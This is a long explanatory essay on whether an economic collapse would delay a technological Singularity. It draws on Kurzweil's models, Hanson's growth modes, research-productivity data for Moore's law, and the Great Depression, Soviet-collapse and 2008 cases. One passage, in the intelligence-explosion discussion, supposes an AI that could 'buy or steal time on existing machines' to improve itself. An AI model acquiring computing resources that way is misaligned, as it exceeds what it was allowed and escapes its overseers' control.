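# Would economic collapse delay a technological Singularity?

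## What do "Singularity", "economic collapse" and "delay" mean here?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period, usually brought about by machines smarter than people, in which technology advances too fast for past trends to predict what follows. Some people think the Singularity requires a working industrial economy, so an economic collapse would delay or prevent it. Others think technology advances at its own pace and that economic slumps barely affect it.

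The debate developed between 2005 and 2010. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted the Singularity for around 2045. In the same years, some energy writers expected world oil production to peak soon and then decline, taking economic growth down with it. Events seemed to support them. *Temporary recession or the end of growth?* recounts that oil production stopped growing between 2005 and 2008 and prices rose to records. The financial crisis followed. In December 2008 *The singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Resource Insights, criticised Kurzweil by name. It argued that people credit technology with what cheap energy does, and noted that fossil fuels still made up 86 per cent of the world's fuel by energy content. In May 2010 a computer scientist took the opposite view on another blog, Early Warning. *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil*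 (2010) ranks the Singularity as the greatest threat to humanity, followed by climate change and peak oil, with the financial crisis below all three.

### Three meanings of Singularity

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) treats the Singularity as a steady acceleration of technology as a whole. He thinks the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. He expects no single moment of take-off. He expects growth rates to stay finite but to become so high before the middle of the century that the curve looks vertical to ordinary people living through it.

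The statistician I. J. Good had described something more specific forty years earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In this process, called an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI produces a better one in less time. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, built on Good's account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He insisted that without superhuman intelligence the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

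(The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), files Vinge separately from Good, because Vinge's main point was that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. For the effects of a collapse the difference hardly matters. Both of them need the smarter mind first.)

For the economist Robin Hanson, a singularity is a jump in the growth rate of the whole economy, and it has happened before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years when people were hunter-gatherers. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry then cut the doubling time of world output to about 15 years. He writes that another jump of the same size, 60- to 250-fold, would have the economy doubling every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors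 gives three weeks to three months. His shorter figures fit better with Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which puts the underlying doubling time of the industrial economy at about six years. He thinks machines that could do most human mental work would be enough to cause the jump, even if none of them were smarter than a person. A milder, related idea is "explosive growth", which Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* sets at 30 per cent a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

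A Singularity in Hanson's sense cannot happen during a collapse, because it is a growth jump and a collapsing economy is not doubling every month. How far an earlier collapse pushes the jump back depends on why such jumps occur. In Hanson's simplest explanation, a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, so a collapse delays the jump by however long the economy needs to regain the lost ground. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) ties the date to saving instead, with very fast growth starting only when the share of capital that goes into making more capital reaches a threshold. He estimates that the world was at 13 per cent of that threshold in 1750 and 68 per cent in 1995, which leaves about a century and a half to go. A slump that cut saving would delay reaching the threshold.

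There is also a version without steps. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, observes that the bigger the world economy has become, the faster it has doubled, on average. Ben Garfinkel went back over the historical evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and a reply to his post puts the claim into one equation:

g = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. The economy grows exponentially if B is zero, but if B is positive, its growth rate rises with its size and the projected curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The reply estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. Integrating the equation gives the time left before that date as 1/(s · B · y^B), so a one-off loss of a quarter of world output would lengthen the wait by about 17 per cent, and a loss of half by about 46 per cent.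 Such curves are not reliable for predicting calendar dates (the one that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004), but they do imply that a smaller economy means a later Singularity if size drives growth.

Kurzweil's definition doesn't mention output or employment, so anyone who thinks a collapse would slow the acceleration he describes has to show how. Technology can change enormously without much change in the rate of economic growth. Hanson notes that world output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change. But Kurzweil's forecast does depend partly on spending. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached 2045, and the calculation includes the world's yearly spending on computation, which was over $100 billion when he wrote.

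Whether a depression would delay an intelligence explosion depends on what drives the loop of self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows a quantity from reactor physics called k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to, and asks what the equivalent is for improvements in intelligence. If k is below one, the loop dies out, because faster chips accomplish little more than slower ones did and chipmakers have too little reason to build new factories. If k is slightly above one, the world economy keeps doing most of the work of improving AI for some time, and a depression would presumably slow that work down. If k is well above one, an AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing machines, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, so a depression that began after that point might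 hardly matter. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone from those that also need better chips or better ways of producing them. Even in the most explosive case, though, somebody has to build the first such AI in the ordinary economy.

### Three grades of collapse

"Economic collapse" can mean events of very different severity. The mildest that matters here is an AI investment crash, a sharp fall in spending on AI companies, chips and data centres, with or without a wider recession. The end of the Internet bubble of 1997–2000 was a similar event. Kurzweil claims that adoption of the Internet and online commerce grew smoothly through both boom and bust, and that only share prices became unrealistic. His claim is about use, however, and people can keep using what was built during a boom long after the companies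 that built it have gone bankrupt.

A depression is a deep, lasting fall in output and employment that leaves industry able to produce. In the standard case, the Great Depression of the 1930s, factories stood idle because they lacked customers, and they could start again when the customers came back. Writing about the crisis of 2008, the Early Warning blogger points out that debt is not a physical quantity. A society that has promised more than it can pay has to renegotiate, which hurts, but it keeps all its physical means of production.

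An industrial collapse is the loss of the ability to produce electricity, chips and other complex goods at scale. The modern world as a whole has never gone through one, so the cases are hypothetical. Korowicz's *Tipping point near-term systemic implications of a Peak in global Oil production* describes one that begins as a panic. Once governments, companies and the public accept that oil production has peaked, frightened owners of paper assets rush to exchange them for the far smaller stock of durable physical ones, which helps to bring down the financial and economic system permanently. A panic might not be able to do that, since the world has survived many, but the scenario illustrates how a shallow collapse may turn into a deep one.

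Slow technological progress can also be the cause of an economic collapse rather than its result. A reader commenting at The New Atlantis says the investor Peter Thiel worries that the economy will collapse because it has borrowed against future growth. If that growth fails to arrive because technology advances slowly, then slow technology has caused the collapse, and anyone who later sees the two together could easily think the collapse came first.

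In AI, an investment crash would first affect compute, the amount of calculation used to train AI systems, run them or experiment on them. Compute takes chips, electricity and money. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same AI capability for less compute. If a new method halves the compute a job needs, the owner of a fixed set of chips gains as much as they would by doubling the set, so capability can keep rising for a while after they stop buying chips. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself spends on them.

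### Delay, and the other possible answers

A delay is how much later the Singularity arrives than it would have without the collapse. It can be shorter than the slump. For example, ten years of progress at half speed would delay the Singularity by five years if progress then returned to its old speed.

A collapse might instead have no effect, which is roughly what one would expect from Kurzweil's account of smooth growth through boom and bust. Or it might prevent the Singularity, but only if something made recovery permanently impossible rather than just slow. Peak-oil writers think the depletion of the fuels that industry was built on could do this.

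The remaining possibility is that hard times hasten the Singularity, and *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil* gives a reason to take it seriously. Some peak-oil writers expected scarce energy to bring back human labour in place of machines. The blogger responds with the example of a company considering replacing its security guards with robots. A guard drives a pickup truck to work and may fly somewhere on holiday once a year, while a robot uses a little electricity and no oil. Less oil therefore need not mean less automation, and the blogger suspects that people's ingenuity in escaping the financial crisis and peak oil will only bring forward the day when the economy no longer needs them. More automation is still some way short of an intelligence explosion, so this argument at most supports the claim that hard times would hasten the Singularity, without indicating by how much.

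Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that technology needs an economy at all, and the second is that its pace follows the economy's ups and downs. The Resource Insights blogger defends the first, arguing that without cheap energy nobody could have built the infrastructure or put so many people to work on inventing things. Kurzweil, writing about the Internet bubble, denies the second. They could both be right, just as a hospital cannot run without electricity even though the number of patients it cures does not rise and fall with the price of power. If both are right, we should expect an AI investment crash or a depression to change the date of the Singularity very little, but an industrial collapse to change it enormously.

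## Why do some hold that technology advances whatever the economy does?

The main evidence for this view is a chart of how much computing power a given sum has bought since 1900. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second 49 well-known calculators and computers each gave for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled about every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that the progression shows no sign of the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War.

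The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson drew a broader conclusion from the same chart. In Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), a talk he gave during a recession, he said there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". He called the pace of innovation exogenous to the economy, meaning that something outside the economy sets it. He accepted that individual companies come and go. But university labs, he said, were booming in spite of the recession, and companies that brought out new products afterwards might find pent-up demand waiting for them. (Labs also need money, of course. A recession may spare them for a while if governments keep paying, which is different from their not depending on the economy.)

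Kurzweil explains the curve by feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Any one method of building computers eventually reaches its limits, but so far engineers have always found another. He counts five methods: the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and another method to take over.

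A depression might do little to stop this process. It can bankrupt a computer company, but the engineers don't forget what they know, and others can still use their published results. Competition also continues, since firms that are short of money may want a cheaper machine more than ever. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes Kurzweil as saying that to stop the progression we would have to "repeal capitalism" and all economic competition. So even Kurzweil thinks progress depends on a competitive economy, though he thinks the economy remains competitive through ordinary slumps.

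### The snap-back claim

Kurzweil also claims that recessions do no lasting damage to the economy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth. After each one, he writes, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been had the recession never happened. *The Accelerating Rate of Change*, a blog post, quotes him making the same point and adding that recessions cause no permanent slowdown or delay in the underlying growth. He is denying both a level loss, which leaves the economy smaller but growing as fast as before, and a growth loss, which leaves it growing more slowly.

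This is a claim about output, so it doesn't show that technology kept advancing during the slump. Kurzweil connects output to technology by treating technology as the cause of economic growth. If knowledge keeps accumulating through a depression, factories can reopen with better methods than before, and the economy can catch up quickly. Whether output does return to its old trend has to be checked against the historical record.

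If accelerating technology drives the economy, economic growth should accelerate too, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no obvious increase in US growth. In the years it covers, growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil himself discussed a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The finding supports Jurvetson's position, because it suggests that computing and output can move independently. It also weakens the snap-back claim, because if computing affects output so little, steady progress in computing is a poor reason to expect output to recover.

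### What Kurzweil's equations imply

The appendix contains several mathematical models, and the first two give different answers about a depression. Both use W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for the power of computation, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost. The simpler of these assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

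V = c1 · W

dW/dt = c2 · V

Here c1 and c2 are constants. Substituting the first line into the second gives

dW/dt = c1 · c2 · W

so knowledge grows by a constant percentage each year. The equation has no term for money, researchers or factories, so a depression cannot slow progress in this model. But that is a consequence of what Kurzweil left out. The model would give the same rate of progress whether the world owned one computer or a billion, because V measures only how much calculation a dollar buys, and a cheap design that nobody builds doesn't calculate anything.

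Kurzweil then adds the missing term, though for another reason. He wants to explain why the doubling time has itself been getting shorter, and his explanation is that people devote more and more resources to computing as it improves. He calls these resources N and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. Multiplying money by calculations per dollar gives the total amount of calculation, which is a much more sensible thing for the growth of knowledge to depend on. The equation becomes

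dW/dt = c1 · c2 · N · W

Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, which is c1 · c2 · N. Halving N therefore halves the growth rate, so a doubling that used to take two years takes four. If N falls to zero, progress stops. If N stops growing, knowledge still grows exponentially but no longer accelerates, and Kurzweil's Singularity consists of acceleration. Under this explanation of the acceleration, progress depends on spending.

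A depression still doesn't appear in his results, because he sets N = c3 · e^(c4·t), where t is time and c3 and c4 are two more constants. In other words, he assumes that spending grows smoothly by the calendar. The solution is the double exponential he is looking for:

W = W0 · exp((c1 · c2 · c3 / c4) · e^(c4·t))

where W0 is a constant that sets the starting level. Someone who believes that slumps interrupt spending on computing would reject the assumption about N, and the equations offer no argument for it.

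The snap-back claim could supply one, at least for the years after a slump. In this model the logarithm of W rises in step with total past spending on computing, so a slump delays any given level of knowledge by the time it takes to make up the lost spending. Suppose that spending normally doubles every five years, that a slump holds it at half its trend level for ten years, and that without the slump the Singularity would have come thirty years after the slump began. If spending returns to its old trend as soon as the slump ends, the delay is only about two months, because by then the world spends enough each year to make up the loss quickly. If spending instead resumes its old growth rate from half the trend level, the delay is almost five years. If the Singularity was due just as the slump ended, even an immediate return to trend leaves a delay of about two years and four months. These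 spending figures are only illustrative, but Kurzweil can accept that progress depends on money and still be nearly right about the date, as long as the recovery is complete and the Singularity is some way off.

Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without N. He compares knowledge to a network such as the Internet, whose value he takes to be proportional to n · log(n) when it has n users, and writes

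dW/dt = W + W · ln W

The growth rate is then 1 + ln W, which rises as knowledge accumulates. A depression cannot slow it, but only because Kurzweil has left spending out of the equation, as in the simplest model, without showing that spending makes no difference.

### What the chart measures

The chart cannot show how progress responds to spending, because it plots V and leaves out N. According to the source notes in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, Kurzweil took his data from chronologies of computing, magazine articles, museum websites and a list of machines by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Sources like these record which machines people built, how fast they ran and what they cost. To work out how much computing the world had in a given year, one would also need the number of each machine sold.

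In a slump, growth in calculations per dollar could differ greatly from growth in the total calculation the world can buy. If calculations per dollar double while spending halves, the world can buy no more calculation than before. Manufacturers with unsold stock may also cut their prices, which raises calculations per dollar without any improvement in technology. A low price is of limited use to someone training an AI system who lacks the budget to buy a great many chips.

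As Jurvetson explains, the chart also shows only the machines that led in price and performance in their day, and other products would fill in the space below them. This makes the curve look sturdier than the industry behind it. Most manufacturers could fail in a bad decade, and the line would keep rising as long as one team brought out a better machine.

Even as a record of V, the chart is too coarse to rule out delays of a few years. Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by more than fourteen orders of magnitude over the twentieth century. If computing power per dollar doubles every three years, ten years at half speed would cause a five-year delay, leaving computers about a third as powerful per dollar as they would otherwise have been. That gap would take up about a thirtieth of the chart's height. The chart has only 49 machines for the whole century, some well ahead of their time and others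 behind it, so nobody could reliably see such a dip by eye. The chart is much better evidence against a lasting slowdown. If the Depression had permanently reduced the rate of progress, the curve should have flattened from the 1930s on, but it became steeper.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

People often treat Moore's law as the clearest example of technology advancing by itself. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows continuously at 35 per cent a year. This pace has been steady for decades, but the research effort behind it has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that the doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

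Their 2017 working paper gives the details. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, after estimating how much of it went into semiconductors at the more diversified companies. They then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers, to find out how many researchers the money could have hired. To interpret the result they used a simple identity:

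growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed roughly the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose spending one counts. It is 8-fold on the most conservative measure, which weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 347-fold for Intel alone.

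The chart would therefore show a straight line if the industry kept raising its research effort just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. We can make a rough estimate of how much the extra effort mattered by assuming that each doubling makes the next one harder, by an amount that fits the 18-fold fall, and that half as many researchers make half as much progress. On those assumptions, if the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about ten times by 2014, instead of more than twenty-one times. The best chips of 2014 would have been roughly as dense as the real chips of 1991.

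Halving the number of researchers may cut progress by less than half, though. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and an industry that suddenly expands has to hire less able people, so the last ones hired may add less than the average. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in a robustness check that raises the number of researchers to the power of three quarters, so that halving the number cuts progress by about 40 per cent. They also suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort rose so fast. If so, the ideas missed during a slump would be no harder to find afterwards, and progress could run faster than usual for a while once budgets returned. This is a better argument for technology catching up after a slump than any in Kurzweil's appendix, but it depends on budgets returning.

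(Money may not be the only constraint. *Below the Surface* (2026) observes that physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to disentangle. Where physical limits dominate, spending more would achieve little even in a boom.)

The same evidence counts against Kurzweil's equation with N in it. The economic models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test make the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, just as Kurzweil makes it proportional to N, the resources available. If those models were right, 18 times as many researchers should have made chips improve 18 times as fast. Kurzweil's own figures also conflict with his equation. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, and N should have tripled too. He puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The world would then have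 been spending over $300 billion a year on computing in the age of mechanical calculators, which is absurd.

Spending on computing must have grown far more than threefold, so most of the increase did not speed up progress. Perhaps additional money achieves little because researchers duplicate one another's work, in which case a depression that removed the money would do little harm. Or perhaps progress keeps getting harder and the additional money was needed to keep up the pace, in which case a depression would slow progress almost at once. Bloom and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their main calculation assumes that researchers do not duplicate one another's work, and they say there is no consensus on how much duplication matters. The figures for Moore's law therefore show that steady progress accompanied rapidly growing effort, but it remains uncertain how much a sudden cut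 would slow progress.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

A more cautious version of the view drops the claim about pace altogether. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes what he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. (The summary in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* speaks of all the technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is rather more than Bostrom's wording commits him to.)

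Bostrom argues that there is usually more than one way to develop a capability. If nobody funds one line of research, people may reach the same capability indirectly, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, if superhuman AI is possible, cutting its funding for twenty years would not prevent it as long as science in general continued.

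Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce, or people might never develop something they could have. He also says his view is consistent with technological development depending on economic factors, and he allows that funding can make a capability arrive sooner. The conjecture is about which capabilities people eventually attain, so a collapse that delayed superhuman AI by two hundred years would not be evidence against it.

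The condition about effort also makes the conjecture compatible with much of the view that the Singularity needs an industrial economy. An AI investment crash or a depression would reduce research without ending it, so the conjecture would still apply. A severe enough industrial collapse might end research for good, and then the conjecture would not apply. If a few universities survived a collapse and kept their libraries but could not make new instruments, it isn't clear whether their efforts would have "effectively" ceased. They would still be working, but the general progress that is supposed to make neglected technologies easy would have stopped. If research ceased for a century and then resumed, the conjecture would presumably apply again, since the condition fails only if the effort ends permanently.

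A society could also obtain a capability without having a Singularity. Bostrom accepts that if history were rerun, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only slow and steady invention. His conjecture would still be true if that invention continued for long enough. People might build a machine smarter than themselves after thousands of years, but if they had few computers to run it on and no industry to make more, the intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge expected to follow might be very slow to start.

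## What happened to technology in past economic collapses?

American technology advanced quickly during the Great Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that no comparable period of US history saw more technological progress than 1929–1941. His measure is total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given combination of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

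productivity growth = output growth − a · (capital growth) − (1 − a) · (labour growth)

Here a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The remainder is positive when output grows faster than the hours people work and the machines and buildings they use. Economists treat it as a rough sign of better technology and organisation.

Field calculated the following rates, in per cent a year, from the annual figures of the economists John Kendrick and Robert Solow. The rates cover the private economy outside farming.

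| Period | From Kendrick's figures | From Solow's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.02 | 0.78 |
| 1929–1941 | 2.31 | 2.36 |
| 1941–1948 | 1.29 | 0.89 |

Kendrick himself had concluded that productivity grew more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s. But his comparison ended in 1937, when unemployment was still 14.3 per cent and many factories were producing little for the machinery they had. Field's comparison ends in 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9 per cent. The United States had started rearming by then, but it had done only 2.5 per cent of its military spending for 1941 to 1945, so war production can't explain much of the growth.

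Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, think these rates are too high because Kendrick did not fully account for education. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 who went to high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent in 1938. Better-educated workers produce more even with the same technology, so their improvement should count as growth in labour. After correcting for this and for the changing mix of capital, Bakker and colleagues find that productivity in the whole private economy grew by 1.86 per cent a year in 1929–1941, compared with Field's 2.27 per cent. Their estimate for 1929–1941 is lower than the 1.98 per cent they give for 1948–1960 and the 2.21 per cent for 1960–1973.

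Field has moved in the other direction. He thinks the economy still had idle capacity in 1941, and in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) he puts productivity growth outside farming at almost 3 per cent a year. Bakker and colleagues reply that wages and prices were already rising fast in 1941, which would be odd if much capacity stood idle. They probably have the better of this argument, but it matters little here. On their figures too, productivity in the private economy grew faster in 1929–1941 than in any earlier period they measured, including the boom of the 1920s. (In manufacturing alone, they find that the 1920s were much faster.)

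But productivity can rise long after the inventions responsible for it. Factories gained a great deal from replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, mostly in the 1920s. The number of people doing research is a more direct test. According to Field, American companies employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Between 1933 and 1940 that number grew about 14 per cent a year, despite high unemployment. Companies also founded 73 laboratories a year in 1929–1936, compared with 66 a year in 1919–1928. DuPont brought out nylon and Teflon, and Philo Farnsworth developed television with venture capital.

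(Some of the increase may have come before the crash. In his 2003 paper Field reports that the number of research scientists and engineers rose by 72.9 per cent between 1929 and 1933. Set beside the figure for 1927, that would mean companies hired almost nobody in the last two years of the boom, which is hard to believe.)

Inventors who worked for themselves did much worse. In *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022) compared places the crisis hit hard with places it hit less hard, before and after it struck. In the hard-hit places, independent inventors patented much less for a long time, mostly because they had lost access to finance, while large firms became more innovative. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* reports that, nationally, independent patents plunged in the 1930s and never recovered,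 while firms' patents fell much less. The lost patents may not have been very important. In *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, Babina and colleagues found no observable change in how often later patents cited inventions from the hard-hit places, even though there were fewer to cite. They also found that some of the inventors took jobs in firms, where their patents eventually had more impact.

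Field thinks the Depression spurred progress on the railways, which had little money for new equipment and had to organise themselves better. Their productivity grew by 2.91 per cent a year in 1929–1941, up from 1.63 per cent in the 1920s, although their capital was shrinking after 1931. But he says the advances in chemicals, aviation and electrical machinery were largely independent of the Depression, and came in the same decade partly by luck. Perhaps companies would have hired even more researchers in a boom. The 1930s are good evidence that a depression need not stop technological progress, but we can't tell from them whether this one sped it up or slowed it overall.

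### Computing and the Second World War

Computing may respond to events differently from the economy as a whole. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Hans Moravec, whose list of machines Kurzweil used, plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy. By his account, it rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two. At the earlier pace, computers would not have reached 1980's power per dollar until about 2020.

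Moravec says the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the war. The economist William Nordhaus finds an even sharper break in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered prices and performance for 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper, and estimated how fast the cost of a calculation fell. Before 1945 it fell by 0.6 per cent a year, which is too little to distinguish from no fall. Over the next ten years it fell at a continuous rate of 45 per cent a year, halving about every eighteen months. A break in 1944 fits the data best, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

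The two sets of data disagree about the years before the war. Nordhaus estimates that the best machines of that time calculated only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person working by hand, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's thousandfold gain. He warns that his early figures may contain large errors, since he found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940. These data are too sparse to show whether the Depression slowed computing.

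The break around the war is much clearer, and it counts against Kurzweil's claim that such events don't affect the trend. His three-year doubling time for 1910–1950 averages over the slow period and the start of the fast one. But progress sped up in this case, so the war doesn't support the view that such events slow technology down.

State money explains when the acceleration began better than it explains the decades of rapid progress that followed, when businesses bought more and more computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells, and the British government paid for the codebreaking machine Colossus. Few businesses in 1943 would have spent that much on an untested machine. But engineers already had vacuum tubes from the radio industry, and Nordhaus's list includes calculators built from relays as early as 1939. Somebody would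 probably have built an electronic computer without the war, perhaps five to fifteen years later.

The war held back productivity in most of American industry. Field (2026) writes that manufacturing productivity plummeted between 1941 and 1945 because firms had to switch to products they had little experience making. Shortages also interrupted production. For example, the United States lost access to 97 per cent of its natural rubber when Japan overran South-East Asia. Growth in research employment slowed, and the federal government cut its spending on research outside defence. Computing still advanced, because governments at war wanted it and directed money and engineers to it.

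Total output in the United States rose enormously during the war, so it was not an economic collapse there. But computing appears to have responded strongly to the sudden increase in effort, which makes it harder to believe that a sudden decrease would have no effect.

Nordhaus's data show one slow period for computing after the Second World War, from 1975 to 1985. The cost of a calculation fell by 22 per cent a year in that decade, compared with 36 per cent a year in the decade before and 74 per cent a year in the decade after. The slow decade was also a time of oil shocks and recessions, but one such overlap is only weak evidence that the economy held computing back. Nordhaus could not establish the cause of the slowdown or exactly when it began.

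### Russia after 1991

The closest modern case of collapse in a scientific power is Russia after the Soviet Union ended. Russian output fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998, and research spending fell much further. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *R&D indicators* (2015) puts Soviet spending on research and development at around 5 per cent of GDP in 1990. The UNESCO figures in IndexMundi's *Russia* show 0.97 per cent for Russia in 1996. If output falls by 40 per cent and research's share of it falls from 5 per cent to 1, research spending falls by almost nine-tenths.

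That is only a rough estimate, because the figure for 1990 covers the whole Soviet Union. But *Research and Development in Russia* (Boesman, 1998) reports a similarly severe fall, with the Russian government cutting its research funding by about 76 per cent in real dollars between 1990 and 1996. Some of the lost work was on weapons. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites estimates that the military-industrial complex accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of Soviet research spending. With the Cold War over, the government might have cut much of that even in a healthy economy. Basic research suffered too. Spending on it reached a record low of 0.068 per cent of GDP in 1992, according to CEIC's *Russia Gross Domestic Expenditure on Research and Development*.

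Russia had almost a million researchers at the end of the Soviet period. A US National Academies table with figures for 2000–2010 lists 442,071, although the two counts may not use the same definition. Some scientists changed profession and others emigrated. Physics World reports that Russia's share of the world's physics papers fell to 7.4 per cent by 2004–2008, and quotes a physicist who blames "total neglect of fundamental science" by post-Soviet governments. Russia kept a larger share in nuclear science, about 10.3 per cent.

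Russian research spending rose when the economy recovered, but it never came near its Soviet share of GDP. The National Academies' figures show spending tripling from $10.8 billion in 2000 to $32.8 billion in 2010, and basic research more than tripled its share of GDP between 1992 and 2009. Total research spending, however, peaked at 1.29 per cent of GDP in 2003 and then declined, and www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026) gives the latest figure as 0.97 per cent, the same as in 1996. Governments and companies had found other uses for the money, and many of the people who could have trained new scientists had gone.

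The Soviet Union had built its own computers, many of them copies of IBM designs. During Russia's economic collapse in the 1990s, Russians could import better ones, and much of the domestic industry couldn't compete. The computers Russians used therefore probably improved faster during the collapse than before it, while the country's ability to make computers declined.

Russia's troubles also made little difference to the pace of computing worldwide, because the leading chipmakers were elsewhere. So the Russian case is good evidence of how a collapse affects a country's own research, but not of what would happen if the countries that lead in chips collapsed.

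### The recession of 2008–2009

The financial crisis of 2008 did hit the leading countries, but much less severely. Business research spending in the rich countries fell by a few per cent in 2009, as did international patent applications. Chips kept improving on schedule. Intel began selling chips with 45-nanometre features in late 2007 and 32-nanometre features in early 2010, close to its usual two-year interval.

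This is weaker evidence than it seems that technology advances independently of the economy. A chipmaker starts work on a new manufacturing process years before it sells the first chips, so much of the research behind the chips of 2010 came before the crisis. The industry's sales then recovered before the slump had lasted long enough to affect the next generations of chips.

### Does output snap back?

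Kurzweil's snap-back claim conflicts with the work of the economists Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, who studied a large set of rich, developing and former communist countries. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that most of the output lost in a financial crisis stays lost. Countries made up part of the loss after civil wars, but not after financial crises. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) puts the typical lasting loss at 5 per cent of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign money, and 10 per cent after a banking crisis. In an update with data for 1974–2012, Cerra and Saxena (2017) concluded that recessions of every type cause permanent losses on average.

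Countries varied widely around the average. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 suffered a level loss but regained their old growth rates, while Japan and Thailand suffered a growth loss. Turkey eventually returned to its old trend after its 2000 crisis, and Mexico did better than its old trend after 1994. Kurzweil's account fits Turkey and Mexico fairly well, but it describes the usual outcome poorly.

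The recovery from 2008–2009 was also slower than most forecasters expected. Cerra, Hakamada and Lama (2021) find that low investment is the main reason financial crises permanently reduce output and productivity. New technology often comes inside new equipment, so a company that stops buying equipment also stops getting that technology. An economist quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* judged the lasting damage to the United States much smaller than he had feared six years earlier, but still well above zero.

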